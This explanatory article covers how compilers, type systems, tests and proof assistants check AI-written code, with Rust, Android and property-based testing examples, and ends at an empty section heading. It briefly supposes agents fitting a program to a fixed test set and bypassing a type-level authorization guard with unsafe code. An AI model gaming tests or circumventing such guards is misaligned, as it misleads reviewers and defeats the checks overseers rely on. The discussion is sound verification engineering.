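# Checking AI-written software with compilers, tests and formal proofs

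## How compilers, tests and proof checkers decide whether to accept a program

Programmers have three main ways to check a program automatically. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of its language. A test suite runs the program on particular inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. A proof checker accepts a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. All three are decades old, and people built them to catch their own mistakes. AI models now write code much faster than anyone can read it. In the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) points out that the volume of code awaiting review grows while a reviewer's capacity does not. More of the decision to accept or reject code then falls to the automatic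 checks.

### Sorting a list

A function that sorts a list of numbers should return [1, 2, 3] when given [3, 1, 2]. Its type describes the kind of value it takes and the kind it returns, which here are both lists of numbers. A type checker, usually part of the compiler, rejects code whose parts do not fit together according to their types, whether the programmer wrote those types down or the checker inferred them. For example, it will reject a sorting function that returns a word or tries to divide a number by a list. This is a compile-time check, which means it examines the program's text before the program runs.

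A type checker will accept a sorting function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list, because an empty list is a list of numbers. It will also accept one that sorts from largest to smallest because someone typed the wrong comparison sign, and in most languages one that loops forever. The University of Washington's *CSE341, Fall 2011, Lecture 18 Summary* (2011) gives two more examples: swapped branches in a conditional and an addition where the programmer meant to subtract. No type system can catch them without a full statement of what the program should do.

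A unit test, which tests one small piece of a program, can catch the empty-list function. The test runs the function on [3, 1, 2] and compares the result with the expected value, [1, 2, 3]. Here the expected value is the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. But a function that sorts correctly and drops repeated numbers would pass this test, because [3, 1, 2] has no repeats. This mistake is easy to make, since many languages offer a "set" that holds each value only once, and putting the numbers in a set and reading them out in order looks a lot like sorting.

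Luck partly determines whether a few tests catch a sorting function that drops duplicates. *The Specification Spectrum*, an Imperial College London essay on code that leaves its author's intentions unstated, shows two sample tests for a sort, on [1, 3, 2] and [1, 0, −5]. Neither list repeats a number, so the faulty function passes both. The one example in *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations, sorts the first eleven digits of pi. They contain two 1s, two 3s and three 5s, so the faulty function fails that test.

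Programmers can also leave the choice of inputs to the computer. Property-based testing runs a program on many generated inputs and checks that a general property holds each time. Say the generator makes lists of five numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 999, and the property is that the output has as many elements as the input. The chance that all five numbers differ is

999/1000 × 998/1000 × 997/1000 × 996/1000 ≈ 0.990

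so only about 1% of the lists contain a repeat. A run of 100 tests misses the bug if all 100 lists happen to be free of repeats, and the chance of that is 0.990 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The broken sort gets through more than one run in three.

Testing 1,000 lists lowers the chance of missing the bug to about 1 in 22,000. Generating the numbers from a smaller range helps more. If they range only from 0 to 9, about 70% of the lists contain a repeat, and the tests find the bug almost immediately. But if they range over all 32-bit integers, roughly one list in 430 million contains a repeat, and even a million tests will almost certainly miss the bug.

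Whether a test finds a fault depends on the property it checks as well as on the inputs. Imperial College London's essay describes a property-based test in Hypothesis, a Python library, which checks that no element of the output is larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies that property on every input, so no amount of testing that property will reveal the fault.

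Fuzzing and differential testing are related to property-based testing and differ mainly in their oracle. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes or other failures. Its oracle may check only that the program did not crash, in which case a sort that returns the wrong list without crashing passes. Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so an older version of the function or a standard library's sort can serve as the oracle. The version that drops duplicates then fails as soon as the generator produces a list with a repeated element.

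A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, and one can test the program against it or prove that the program meets it. For a sorting function, "the output is ordered" is not enough, because a function that always returns the empty list meets it, as LiteratePrograms' *Insertion sort (ACL2)* also notes. Adding "and has the same length as the input" rules out that function and a function that drops duplicates, but not one that repeats the first number, turning [3, 1, 2] into [3, 3, 3]. "The output is a rearrangement of the input" is not enough alone either, because a function that returns its input unchanged meets it.

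Software Foundations uses both conditions together:

*for every list l, f(l) is a rearrangement of l, and f(l) is ordered.*

Only correct sorting functions satisfy this specification. A list of numbers has exactly one ordered rearrangement, so the specification allows only one output for each input. The table shows which checks each candidate function passes, where satisfying a specification means satisfying it for all inputs.

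| Function | Type: list in, list out | Test on [3, 1, 2] | Ordered | Ordered, same length | Ordered rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty list | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Sorts, drops duplicates | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Repeats the first number | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Returns the input unchanged | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
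| Sorts correctly | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Testing can never establish the last column, because there are infinitely many lists, but a proof can. Insertion sort, the method in the Software Foundations chapter, first sorts everything after the first number and then inserts the first number where it belongs. The proof follows the structure of the code and needs two facts about inserting. Inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered, and the result contains exactly the old numbers plus the new one. The function is clearly correct on the empty list. Given the two facts, if it is correct on every list of some length, it is also correct on every list one number longer, so it is correct on all lists.

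A formal proof is a computer-checked argument that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. People and AI models write these proofs in proof assistants such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which check each step.

A proof that a program matches its specification does not establish that the specification is right. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, treats the two as entirely separate questions. *Software Foundations* partly addresses this by writing the specification in two ways and proving that they agree. For example, one can define "ordered" by comparing each number with its neighbour, or by comparing the numbers at any two positions. The definitions are equivalent, but proving insertion sort correct directly from the second takes much more work.

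A type check generally covers all inputs for a limited property. A test covers chosen inputs for any property someone can observe by running the program, such as speed, memory use or the look of a web page. A proof covers all inputs, but only for the stated property. The sorting specification above sets no time limit, so a function that took a year to sort ten numbers would satisfy it.

### Why a sound checker rejects some correct programs

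A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the rule it enforces. It is complete if it never rejects a program that follows the rule. Both properties are relative to a particular rule, such as "never treat a word as a number". A sound type checker can accept the empty-list sort because it breaks no rule about types.

A type system's soundness has to be proved. The Brown University textbook chapter *Safety and Soundness* describes type checking as a prediction: if the checker gives an expression the type "number" and running the expression produces a value, that value will be a number. The usual proof has two parts. "Progress" means that an expression that passes the checker is either a finished value or can take another step of computation. "Preservation" means that the step leaves the expression's type unchanged. For example, 5 + (2 × 3) becomes 5 + 6 and then 11, and its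 type is "number" at each step.

Such a theorem comes with a list of errors that may still occur at run time, typically including division by zero and reading past the end of an array. The chapter presents this as a strength, because any error not on the list provably cannot happen.

Tests are not sound in this sense, as the 37% figure shows. But if the oracle is right, a failed test always points to a real fault and comes with an input that triggers it, whereas a type checker can reject a program that would have run without error.

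That is not a matter of careless engineering. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, rules out any general method for deciding what programs do. Pick a property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine, correctly and in finite time, whether it has that property. A function of two lines shows why. Suppose its declared type promises a list:

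```
run(P)
return "hello"
```

P stands for any other program. If P finishes, the function returns a word, which is the wrong kind of value. If P runs forever, the second line never executes, so the function never returns anything wrong. A checker that always judged this function correctly would therefore determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every P.

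A checker must therefore sometimes run forever, accept a program that breaks the rule, or reject one that keeps it. Designers of type systems mostly choose the third option. An ordinary type checker rejects the function above because of its second line, without working out whether P stops. The University of Washington's lecture notes give a smaller example in the language Racket, `(if #f (/ 3 0) 42)`. Since `#f` means "false", the division by zero never happens and the answer is always 42. A compile-time rule against dividing by zero would still reject the expression.

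The borrow checker in the programming language Rust applies similarly cautious rules to memory. It rejects code that could use memory after the program has freed it or change shared data unsafely, including some code that would have been harmless. Many languages therefore provide an escape hatch, a feature that lets programmers bypass a check for a piece of code. Rust has "unsafe", and TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, has "any". Programmers who use these features are responsible for following the rule themselves.

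A checker can also accept more programs, without being disabled, if the author supplies the reasons the code is correct. Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must work out the answer from arbitrary code alone. A checker that is given the reasons only has to verify them, which it can do mechanically in finite time. A type annotation is a small reason and a formal proof a large one. However, a proof checker rejects every correct program that comes without an acceptable proof.

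### From simple types to proofs

Type checkers and proof checkers lie on one range, and a programmer can move along it by degrees.

The simplest types are ones such as "number" and "list of numbers". Refinement types add a logical condition to a simple type, so "integer" might become "integer v with 0 ≤ v". Jhala and Vazou (2020), in *Refinement Types*, call the method a "tunable knob". A programmer might begin by ruling out divisions by zero and later add conditions until the types describe everything a routine must do.

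Suppose a function that reads an array requires an index i with 0 ≤ i < length. At each place where the program calls the function, the checker collects the facts that hold there and tests whether they imply that i is in range. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for values that make the facts true but put i out of range. If there are none, the call is safe. Code that reads the last element, at position length − 1, fails this check unless it first makes sure that the array is not empty, because the solver finds the case where the length is 0 and the index is −1. Jhala and Vazou restrict the conditions to a logic in which the solver can always reach an answer, so that acceptance does not depend on a particular solver's heuristics.

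The same method can describe an ordered list. Jhala and Vazou allow only two ways to build one. The empty list is ordered, and a number x may be added to the front of an ordered list if every element already in it is at least x. A list in the wrong order therefore cannot be built. Their type for the insertion function requires a number and an ordered list as input, and an ordered list one element longer as output.

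The type checker examines each branch of the code. In the branch where the new number x is at most the first element y, it accepts putting x at the front because y is at most every element after it. A sort with the type "list in, ordered list of the same length out" can't always return the empty list or drop duplicates, and the checker establishes this before anyone runs a test. The function that repeats the first number still passes, because the type doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

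Dependent types go further and let a type mention values freely. In the example from Imperial College London's essay, the type of a matrix multiplication requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. In a proof assistant based on dependent types, a mathematical statement is itself a type, and its proof is a value of that type. The type "2 + 2 = 4" has a value, but nobody can legitimately construct one for the type "2 + 2 = 5". A proof of "For every list, the output of this sort is an ordered rearrangement of it" is in effect a program that turns any list into evidence about that list. Checking a proof is therefore just type checking, as the software developer Dan Abramov explains to readers who come from TypeScript.

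Most people do not write such values by hand. They use tactics, small programs that construct proofs or parts of them. According to Lean's reference manual, whatever a tactic produces goes to the kernel, the small core that makes the final decision to accept a proof. A faulty tactic can therefore fail to find a proof, but it cannot by itself get an invalid one accepted. Lean also has an escape hatch, the word "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. The kernel is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a passed check to be reliable, including the specification and the hardware.

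### How an agent uses a check

A coding agent is an AI model that works in a loop, writing code, running tools and reacting to their output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request from the user can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

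Compilers, test suites and proof assistants are all tools in this sense. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the errors, search for and read the relevant files, edit those files and run the tests again.

Suppose the task is the sorting function, and the model's first attempt collects the numbers in a set and returns the set. The compiler reports the line and says that it returns a set where the function is declared to return a list. That message goes into the prompt, and the model adds a conversion. The code now compiles and passes the test on [3, 1, 2]. A test on [3, 1, 3] fails, and the report gives the input, the expected output [1, 3, 3] and the actual output [1, 3]. The model then rewrites the function without the set. A proof assistant would instead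 display the statement that remains to be proved, here that the output is a rearrangement of the input, and no proof attempt could succeed for the version that uses a set.

The model decides when the loop ends, whether or not a check has passed. In Codex, the loop ends when the model sends a message instead of another tool request. In the basic loop described in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context. Software projects therefore often add a gate after the loop, which is a check that code must pass before the project accepts it. The gate is usually a continuous integration system that runs the compiler, the tests and sometimes fuzzers or proof checks on every proposed change, regardless of what the agent reported about its own runs.

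## The case for relying mainly on the compiler

A Rust program cannot run until it passes the compiler's checks, whereas a project can go without tests and an agent can skip the ones it has. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made the case for relying on these checks in January 2026: "rust is a perfect language for agents, given that if it compiles it's ~correct", where "~" means "roughly" (quoted in Matsakis, 2026, *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*).

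Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's lead designers, who works at Amazon, agrees with Brockman up to a point. He argues that tests were never enough to show that a program is correct, and that they fall far short when agents write the code. An agent's code often passes his first few tests, then fails the next one so strangely that he cannot imagine how the bug arose. When he investigates, he finds that the agent misunderstood the logic he wanted. He thinks a type system like Rust's keeps the agent on track by limiting what it can write.

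But types have limits too, as he says in adapting a famous remark about testing by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Type systems can show the absence of bugs, but not the presence of correctness." His own anecdote illustrates this, since code based on a misunderstanding of the task can still have consistent types. The story is therefore better evidence against relying on tests than for relying on types.

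Others leave out this limit. In a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, one speaker said that the correct answer in Rust is whatever the compiler accepts. That can't be right, because the compiler would accept a sort function that always returns the empty list. A more careful version, in a USENIX article, is that a Rust program that compiles is "probably correct", at least in the sense that it hides no memory or type errors.

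Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, such as memory safety, from properties specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once." A sound compiler can guarantee a universal property for all the code it accepts, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### What a strict compiler rules out

Suppose an online shop's software lists the states of an order as pending, shipped and cancelled. In Rust, a `match` expression that chooses what to do in each state has to cover all of them. If an agent adds a fourth state, "refunded", the compiler rejects every `match` that does not handle it. An agent can get around this with a catch-all branch that treats any other state the same way, so the protection depends on how the existing code was written.

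Absent values are another common source of failures. In many languages, a variable that should hold a customer may hold "null", meaning nothing, and the program crashes when it tries to read the customer's name. A Rust function that might not find a customer returns an `Option<Customer>` instead of a `Customer`. The compiler rejects code that uses an `Option<Customer>` as if it were a `Customer`, so the code has to handle the case where there is no customer. A similar type, `Result`, covers operations that can fail, such as reading a file.

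Many languages report errors through exceptions, which interrupt the program and travel up through the code until something catches them. In *A Language For Agents*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) finds that agents try to catch every exception they can, log it and recover badly. He suggests that typed results might work better, though he thinks they are still awkward to combine. Typed results show each possible failure in a function's type, but they don't ensure that the agent handles it sensibly. An agent can still call `unwrap`, which stops the program if the value is missing.

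Rust's ownership rules go further than most type systems. Each value has one owner, and when the owner goes out of scope, Rust frees the memory or closes the network connection, so the programmer doesn't have to remember to. Code can also move a value to a new owner, after which the old owner can no longer use it.

The same rules prevent data races, in which two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same data without coordination and at least one of them changes it. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one addition is lost. This depends on timing, so a test can pass a thousand times before it fails. In Rust, a thread can take over a value, or several threads can read it together, but the compiler rejects unsynchronized changes to shared data. The compiler does not prevent every fault in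 multi-threaded code, and two threads can still wait for each other forever.

Tratt (2026) describes in *Local Reasoning for Global Properties* how the single-threaded software that builds his website had become slow. Experience had taught him to expect months of obscure crashes from multi-threaded programs, and he had given up writing them. In Rust, making the software multi-threaded took him less than five minutes, and the new version has worked since the first try.

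Laurence Tratt thinks this kind of guarantee could matter for AI because models often write good individual functions but struggle with code that requires an understanding of the whole program. Ronacher similarly observes that agents usually work with a few files loaded and know little about the rest. If an agent changes a function so that it needs an extra piece of information, code in forty other files may still call it the old way. A Rust compiler reports all of those calls. In plain Python, each one fails only when the program reaches it, which may be weeks later. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that, according to GitHub, about 87% of the pull requests (proposed changes) that agents start affect more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

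### Why compiler errors suit an agent

A compiler error usually points an agent to the line it has to fix, whereas the mistake behind a failed test may be several functions away. Daniel Szoke, who maintains Rust software at the company Sentry, argues in *Why Rust is the Ideal Language for Vibe-Coding* (2026) that people therefore pay too much attention to whether a model's first attempt runs. He cares more about whether the agent gets specific feedback for its next revision.

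Checks are also more useful when the agent can't ignore the result. Ronacher would like one command that checks everything and reports whether it all worked. TypeScript doesn't provide this because code that fails its type checks can often run anyway, which gives the agent contradictory signals. He also finds that agents skip optional tools, such as the language servers that give a code editor the type of each expression, but they can't skip Rust's type checker because code that fails it won't compile.

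All this explains how compiler errors could help, but not how much they do. Ronacher himself wrote in *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025) that agents do well with TypeScript, but that he did not know whether they do any better than with plain JavaScript.

### Turning a project's own rule into a type

Programmers can also use types to make the compiler enforce some rules of their own. Suppose a company really cares that nobody deletes an account without authorization. A person writes the following Rust code and leaves the rest of the application to an agent.

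```
mod auth {
    pub struct AuthorizedUser { id: UserId }

    pub fn authorize(session: &Session) -> Option<AuthorizedUser> {
        // check the login and the user's permissions
    }
}

fn delete_account(user: AuthorizedUser, account: AccountId) {
    // delete the account
}
```

The word `pub` makes something visible outside the module `auth`. The field `id` has no `pub`, so only code inside the module can create an `AuthorizedUser`, and the only function there that does so is `authorize`. Now the agent writes a page for administrators and forgets about authorization. It has a user's ID at hand, so it passes that to `delete_account`. The compiler replies with something like this:

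```
error[E0308]: mismatched types
  --> src/admin.rs:42:20
   |
42 |     delete_account(user_id, account);
   |                    ^^^^^^^ expected `AuthorizedUser`, found `UserId`
```

If the agent tries to build an `AuthorizedUser` itself, the compiler reports an error because the field is private. So the agent calls `authorize`, which returns an `Option`, and has to handle the case where the user has no permission. Even the lazy solution, `unwrap`, is safe here, because the program stops before it deletes anything. The agent could still forge the value with Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which lets code bypass some of the compiler's checks, but a project can set the compiler to reject unsafe code.

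The person who writes the types can constrain the agent's code without watching the agent work. Even if the agent has never seen the company's security policy and writes two hundred pages of the application that delete accounts, a reviewer can check whether every deletion goes through authorization by reading one short module.

But `authorize` may itself be wrong. If it returns an `AuthorizedUser` for anyone who is logged in, the code still compiles and any customer can delete accounts. The compiler checks that the value came from `authorize`, not that `authorize` applies the right rule. The signature of `delete_account` also requires an authorized user and an account without connecting the two, so a user with permission to delete one account could delete another. The author can fix this by having `authorize` check a particular account and store it inside the `AuthorizedUser`, so that `delete_account`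 no longer takes the account separately. Even then, no type will stop an agent from writing a database command elsewhere that deletes the account directly.

*Five-Point Haskell* (Le, 2026) discusses a 2022 outage at the software company Atlassian that was caused partly by a mistake of this kind. Operators passed the IDs of whole customer sites to a process meant to receive app IDs. If both kinds of ID are plain text, the compiler can't distinguish them. Le's remedy is to give each kind its own type, so that a call to delete an app with a site's ID does not compile. Someone still has to assign the right type when an ID enters the program from outside. In Le's version, each stored ID carries a label, and the program rejects any ID with the wrong label.

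Some requirements can't be expressed as types. In a follow-up post, *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), Matsakis gives the example of a warning that every relevant form must display prominently, since no type defines "prominent". He has the agent judge whether the code meets such a requirement and write an evidence file that gives its reasons and lists the code and tests it relied on. A gate then checks that the file exists and that the listed code and tests haven't changed since. If they have, the agent must reconsider.

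The gate cannot check the reasoning, which is in ordinary English, so a passed check shows only that an agent gave a reason based on the current code. Matsakis hopes that later, better agents will reread the files and catch what earlier ones missed. He also expects more use of formal proofs, but doubts that developers will wait for a proof when a mistake would be less trouble. Jane Street's *Formal methods and the future of programming* discusses formal proofs from a trading firm's point of view.

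### What Google found in Android

The best large-scale evidence for strict compilers comes from Google, which has been writing new parts of Android in Rust instead of C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports the results.

| Measure | Rust compared with C and C++ |
|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | 0.2, against about 1,000 |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | about 4 times lower (C++ only) |
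| Time in code review | about 25% less (C++ only) |
| Revisions before acceptance, for changes of similar size | about 20% fewer (C++ only) |

A rollback is the withdrawal of a change that a project has already accepted, usually because it broke something.

The figure of 0.2 per million lines comes from a single vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, which Google found and fixed before release. A rate based on one case is uncertain, but if the true rate were 1.1 per million lines, the expected number would be 5.5, and the chance of finding one or none would be under 3%. Even that rate is about 900 times lower than the one for C and C++. A bigger worry is that the C and C++ figure is historical, and people have had much longer to find the flaws in old code than in new Rust code. This could account for some of the difference, but it is hard to believe that it accounts for a factor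 of a thousand.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is inside "unsafe" blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they should have produced about 200 vulnerabilities. Jeff Vander Stoep offers several possible reasons they did not: "unsafe" leaves most of Rust's checks on, programmers wrap unsafe code in small safe interfaces, and reviewers check it with special care. The last reason may not apply to a project where agents write the unsafe code and nobody reads it.

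The comparisons of rollbacks and review times cover changes that Android's own developers made from 2023 to 2025, and many of those developers work in both Rust and C++. But Google did not assign tasks to languages at random, so the Rust changes may have been easier, or the C++ changes may have involved older and more tangled code. C++ compilers also check types, so the data compare a stricter compiler with a looser one and provide little evidence about whether any type checker is better than none.

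People also wrote most of these changes. The big rise in agents' share of the work came later. Rojas reports that agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. The memory-safety result should largely carry over to AI-written code, because the borrow checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the code. The other results are less certain to carry over. For example, Vander Stoep thinks review times improved between 2023 and 2024 because the people on the team had become better at Rust.

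### Slower work and less training data

Programmers have long complained that strict languages slow them down. They have to satisfy the compiler before they can try anything out, and it sometimes rejects code that would have worked. Judging by Google's figures, they seem to regain the time later through shorter reviews and fewer rollbacks. The objection is also weaker when agents write the code, because the agents do the extra work.

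In *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, Mark Seemann (2026) responds to the idea that models might as well write machine code if nobody is going to read it. He replies that programming languages provide verifiability as well as readability. He would not trust a model's C program exposed to the internet, even one from a much better model, because C offers so many ways to write insecure code and testing can't easily show that a program is secure. He would prefer a language that makes such mistakes impossible. Features that annoy human programmers, such as refinement types or dependent types, may be worth having when a machine writes the code. *If It Compiles, the Agent Got It Right* (Peters, 2026) argues on economic grounds that as code gets cheaper to write, it makes sense to choose the compiler that checks the most.

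Seemann says the old joke, that Haskell code probably works if it compiles, is funny but untrue, because no compiler can detect that a programmer misunderstood what the customer wanted. He also accepts that people who plan to review a model's code should choose a language they know. A team that moves from Python to Rust for the compiler's extra checks, but can't read Rust well, will be worse at reviewing the code.

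The second objection is that models have seen far more Python and JavaScript than Rust or Haskell. Ronacher agrees that agents do dramatically better in languages that were well represented in their training, but finds that other things matter too. Zig is a newer language that is still changing and is scarce in the training data, but agents can use it if they have the right documentation. Swift is common, yet agents struggle with it because the tools for building Mac and iPhone apps are painful to use.

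The gap also seems to be closing. Tratt writes that AI can now produce large amounts of code in almost any language. A commenter in the Scala forum thread *Type signatures as the human-AI contract* has found stronger types an advantage now that models can write languages other than Python competently. These are individual impressions, and a model that writes a language competently may still use it poorly. The abstract of *RIIIR*, a talk Matsakis gave in June 2026, says that agents "fail to make best use of Rust's idioms". If an agent doesn't use types to express a rule, the compiler can do little to enforce it.

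### What adoption figures can tell us

Developers are using more typed code. TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025, according to GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*. It had an estimated 2.6 million contributors, 66% more than a year earlier. David Tolnay, an engineer at Meta, reported in a post that Matsakis quotes that the company's engineers had written twice as much in-house Rust so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined.

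GitHub attributes part of TypeScript's rise to AI, but it calls its evidence for this "correlative" and also credits popular web frameworks, such as Next.js and Angular, which now set up new projects in TypeScript by default. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* reports that Python, an untyped language, also gained about 850,000 contributors in the same year, a rise of 49%, and was the main language of nearly half of all new AI projects. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub's #1 Programming Language in 2025* (2025) notes that TypeScript led Python by only about 42,000 contributors.

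GitHub also cites an academic study in which 94% of the compilation errors in AI-written code were type errors, and invites readers to imagine 94% of their failures going away. But that figure is a share of only the errors that a compiler caught, and excludes mistakes in code that compiled.

Meta's figure is hard to interpret without the company's totals for other languages, because agents have increased the volume of code everywhere. According to Rojas, commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion in a year. A language could grow that fast without gaining any share.

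People also choose languages for reasons unrelated to checking. In *Fast and Hard Code* (August 2026), Ronacher links the new interest in Rust partly to a fashion for fast software. He argues that agents have made unfamiliar languages easy to use, so marketing now has much more influence on which language people choose. Zig is benefiting too, although it has no borrow checker. Popularity rankings can also change quickly. In October, Slashdot's *Programming Language Popularity Increases for R, Julia, and Rust (but Not Go)* (2026) reported that Rust was gaining in the TIOBE index, a monthly ranking of languages. In November, Go replaced Rust in the top ten, according to *Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026* (2026). Compilers had not changed between the two rankings, and experiments on how models use compiler feedback are a better guide to its value than popularity.

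## The case for relying mainly on tests

Because a test runs the program, it can check things that a compiler can't. Suppose an agent writes the checkout page of an online shop and the code compiles. A test can open the page in a browser at phone width and check that the cookie banner doesn't cover the "Pay" button. Other tests can measure how long the page takes to load when a thousand customers arrive at once, or check that the shop's ten-year-old accounting software can still open the invoices. Ordinary types can't express these requirements. Tests also work in much the same way in every language, and they can run against the real database and operating system, which don't always behave as documented.

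Testing doesn't require a formal specification first, because people can often check an answer much more easily than they can produce one. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can take a long time but anyone can check a finished grid by counting the numbers in each row, column and box. For software that people already use, checking is often harder than writing. Anthropic's model Claude can write a replacement quickly, but it is hard to define what "correct" means because customers rely on quirks of the old version that no test covers. The old version has all of those quirks, so its output can serve as the test oracle for the new one.

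### Four ways to test a program

Say a shop takes half off orders over $100. A unit test creates a $200 order, calls the pricing function and checks that it returns $100. A program called a test runner runs every test in the project and lists the failures. When programmers fix a bug, they usually add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. They keep it as a regression test, which will fail if a later change brings the bug back.

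Unit tests are quick and easy to read, but they cover only the cases someone thought of. A developer who doesn't think to test an unusual case probably didn't consider it when writing the code either, as Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*.

For a property-based test of the pricing function, one sensible property is that a larger order never costs less than a smaller one. In the Hypothesis library, the test might look like this:

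```
@given(integers(0, 200), integers(0, 200))
def test_larger_order_never_costs_less(a, b):
    if a <= b:
        assert price(a) <= price(b)
```

If the library draws the two numbers evenly, about 6% of the pairs break the property, so 100 tests will almost certainly find one. The first might be $87 and $142, which fails because the $142 order costs only $71 in the sale. Hypothesis then tries smaller numbers while the test still fails, and ends with the simplest example, $51 and $101, which makes the cause easy to see. The function does what the shop asked for, so someone has to decide whether to change the sale or drop the property.

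Fuzzing suits programs that read complicated input, such as image files. A file of random bytes is a poor test of a program that reads GIF images, because only about one in 17 million begins with the letters "GIF", and the program rejects the rest immediately. Most modern fuzzers therefore start with a few valid files and change some of their bytes. The fuzzer records which parts of the program run on each changed file. If a file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further, so it gradually gets deeper into the program. Programmers often add checks that stop the program as soon as it reads or writes outside its own memory, since such errors don't always cause a crash.

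Runtime Verification used differential testing on a piece of Linux kernel code that had contained a security flaw. Its engineers copied the original C code out of the kernel, wrote a Rust version with the same interface, and built a fuzzer that fed each input to both. The C code counted the items it would have to store, reserved memory for that many, and then stored them. The flaw arose when the count was too low. The engineers kept the counting step in their test because the simpler option, giving the code a large block of memory from the start, would have prevented the flaw from appearing.

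### How much a run of passed tests establishes

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random from that same use. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them pass is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is about 37%, as it was for the sort that drops duplicates.

A tester usually has the opposite problem. All the tests have passed, and the failure rate is unknown. One can then ask how high the rate could be before a clean run becomes unlikely, say a 5% chance:

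(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* random tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After a thousand passed tests, that bound is 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion passed tests, or about 35 days at a thousand tests per second.

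The rule applies to real use only if the tests are drawn from real use. The sort that drops duplicates will almost certainly pass a million tests on lists of five random 32-bit integers, and the rule will then correctly put its failure rate on such lists below 3 in a million. But a teacher who uses the function to sort the marks of thirty pupils will lose some of them nearly every time, because two pupils in a class that size almost always have the same mark.

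Attackers are an extreme case, because they search for inputs that make the program fail. An agent can also undermine the rule unintentionally, if it keeps editing the program until a fixed set of a thousand tests passes. It may have fitted the program to those tests, and passing them is then only weak evidence about how the program handles other inputs. Running new tests on the finished version solves this problem.

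### An agent that finds properties to test

Property-based testing has always required someone to think of the properties. Muhammad Maaz, Liam DeVoe and two colleagues built an agent that proposes them for existing Python code. It reads a function's name, comments and documentation, looks at how other code uses the function, and infers properties that should hold. It then writes these as Hypothesis tests and runs them. If a test fails, the agent checks whether the code or the test is wrong. If a test passes, it checks whether the test was too trivial to be useful. It reports a bug only when it is confident the bug is real.

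The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 reports on more than 100 popular packages. The researchers checked 50 of them by hand and judged that 28 (56%) described real bugs and that 16 (32%) were also worth reporting to the package's developers. They then had the model score all the reports against a list of criteria. Among the top-scoring reports, 86% described real bugs and 81% were worth reporting.

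One bug was in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, although the distribution contains only positive ones. In another package, a function that should have split a dictionary (a table of names and values) into pieces kept returning the first piece. The agent caught this by rejoining the pieces and comparing the result with the original.

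The agent's judgement was less reliable when the right behaviour was subtle. It reported that a function in the package python-dateutil sometimes put Easter on a day other than Sunday, but the developers replied that this was intended and came from a difference between calendars. The agent's fix for the NumPy bug was also wrong, and the researchers themselves had to trace the error to an unstable calculation.

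Thousands of people use NumPy and its developers test it heavily, so the agent's success there is good evidence that models can extend human testing. But the agent's reports still needed a lot of human checking. Almost half of those in the hand-checked sample were false alarms, and before filing further reports the researchers had three experts review each bug, for an average of an hour per bug.

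### Using the old program to check the new one

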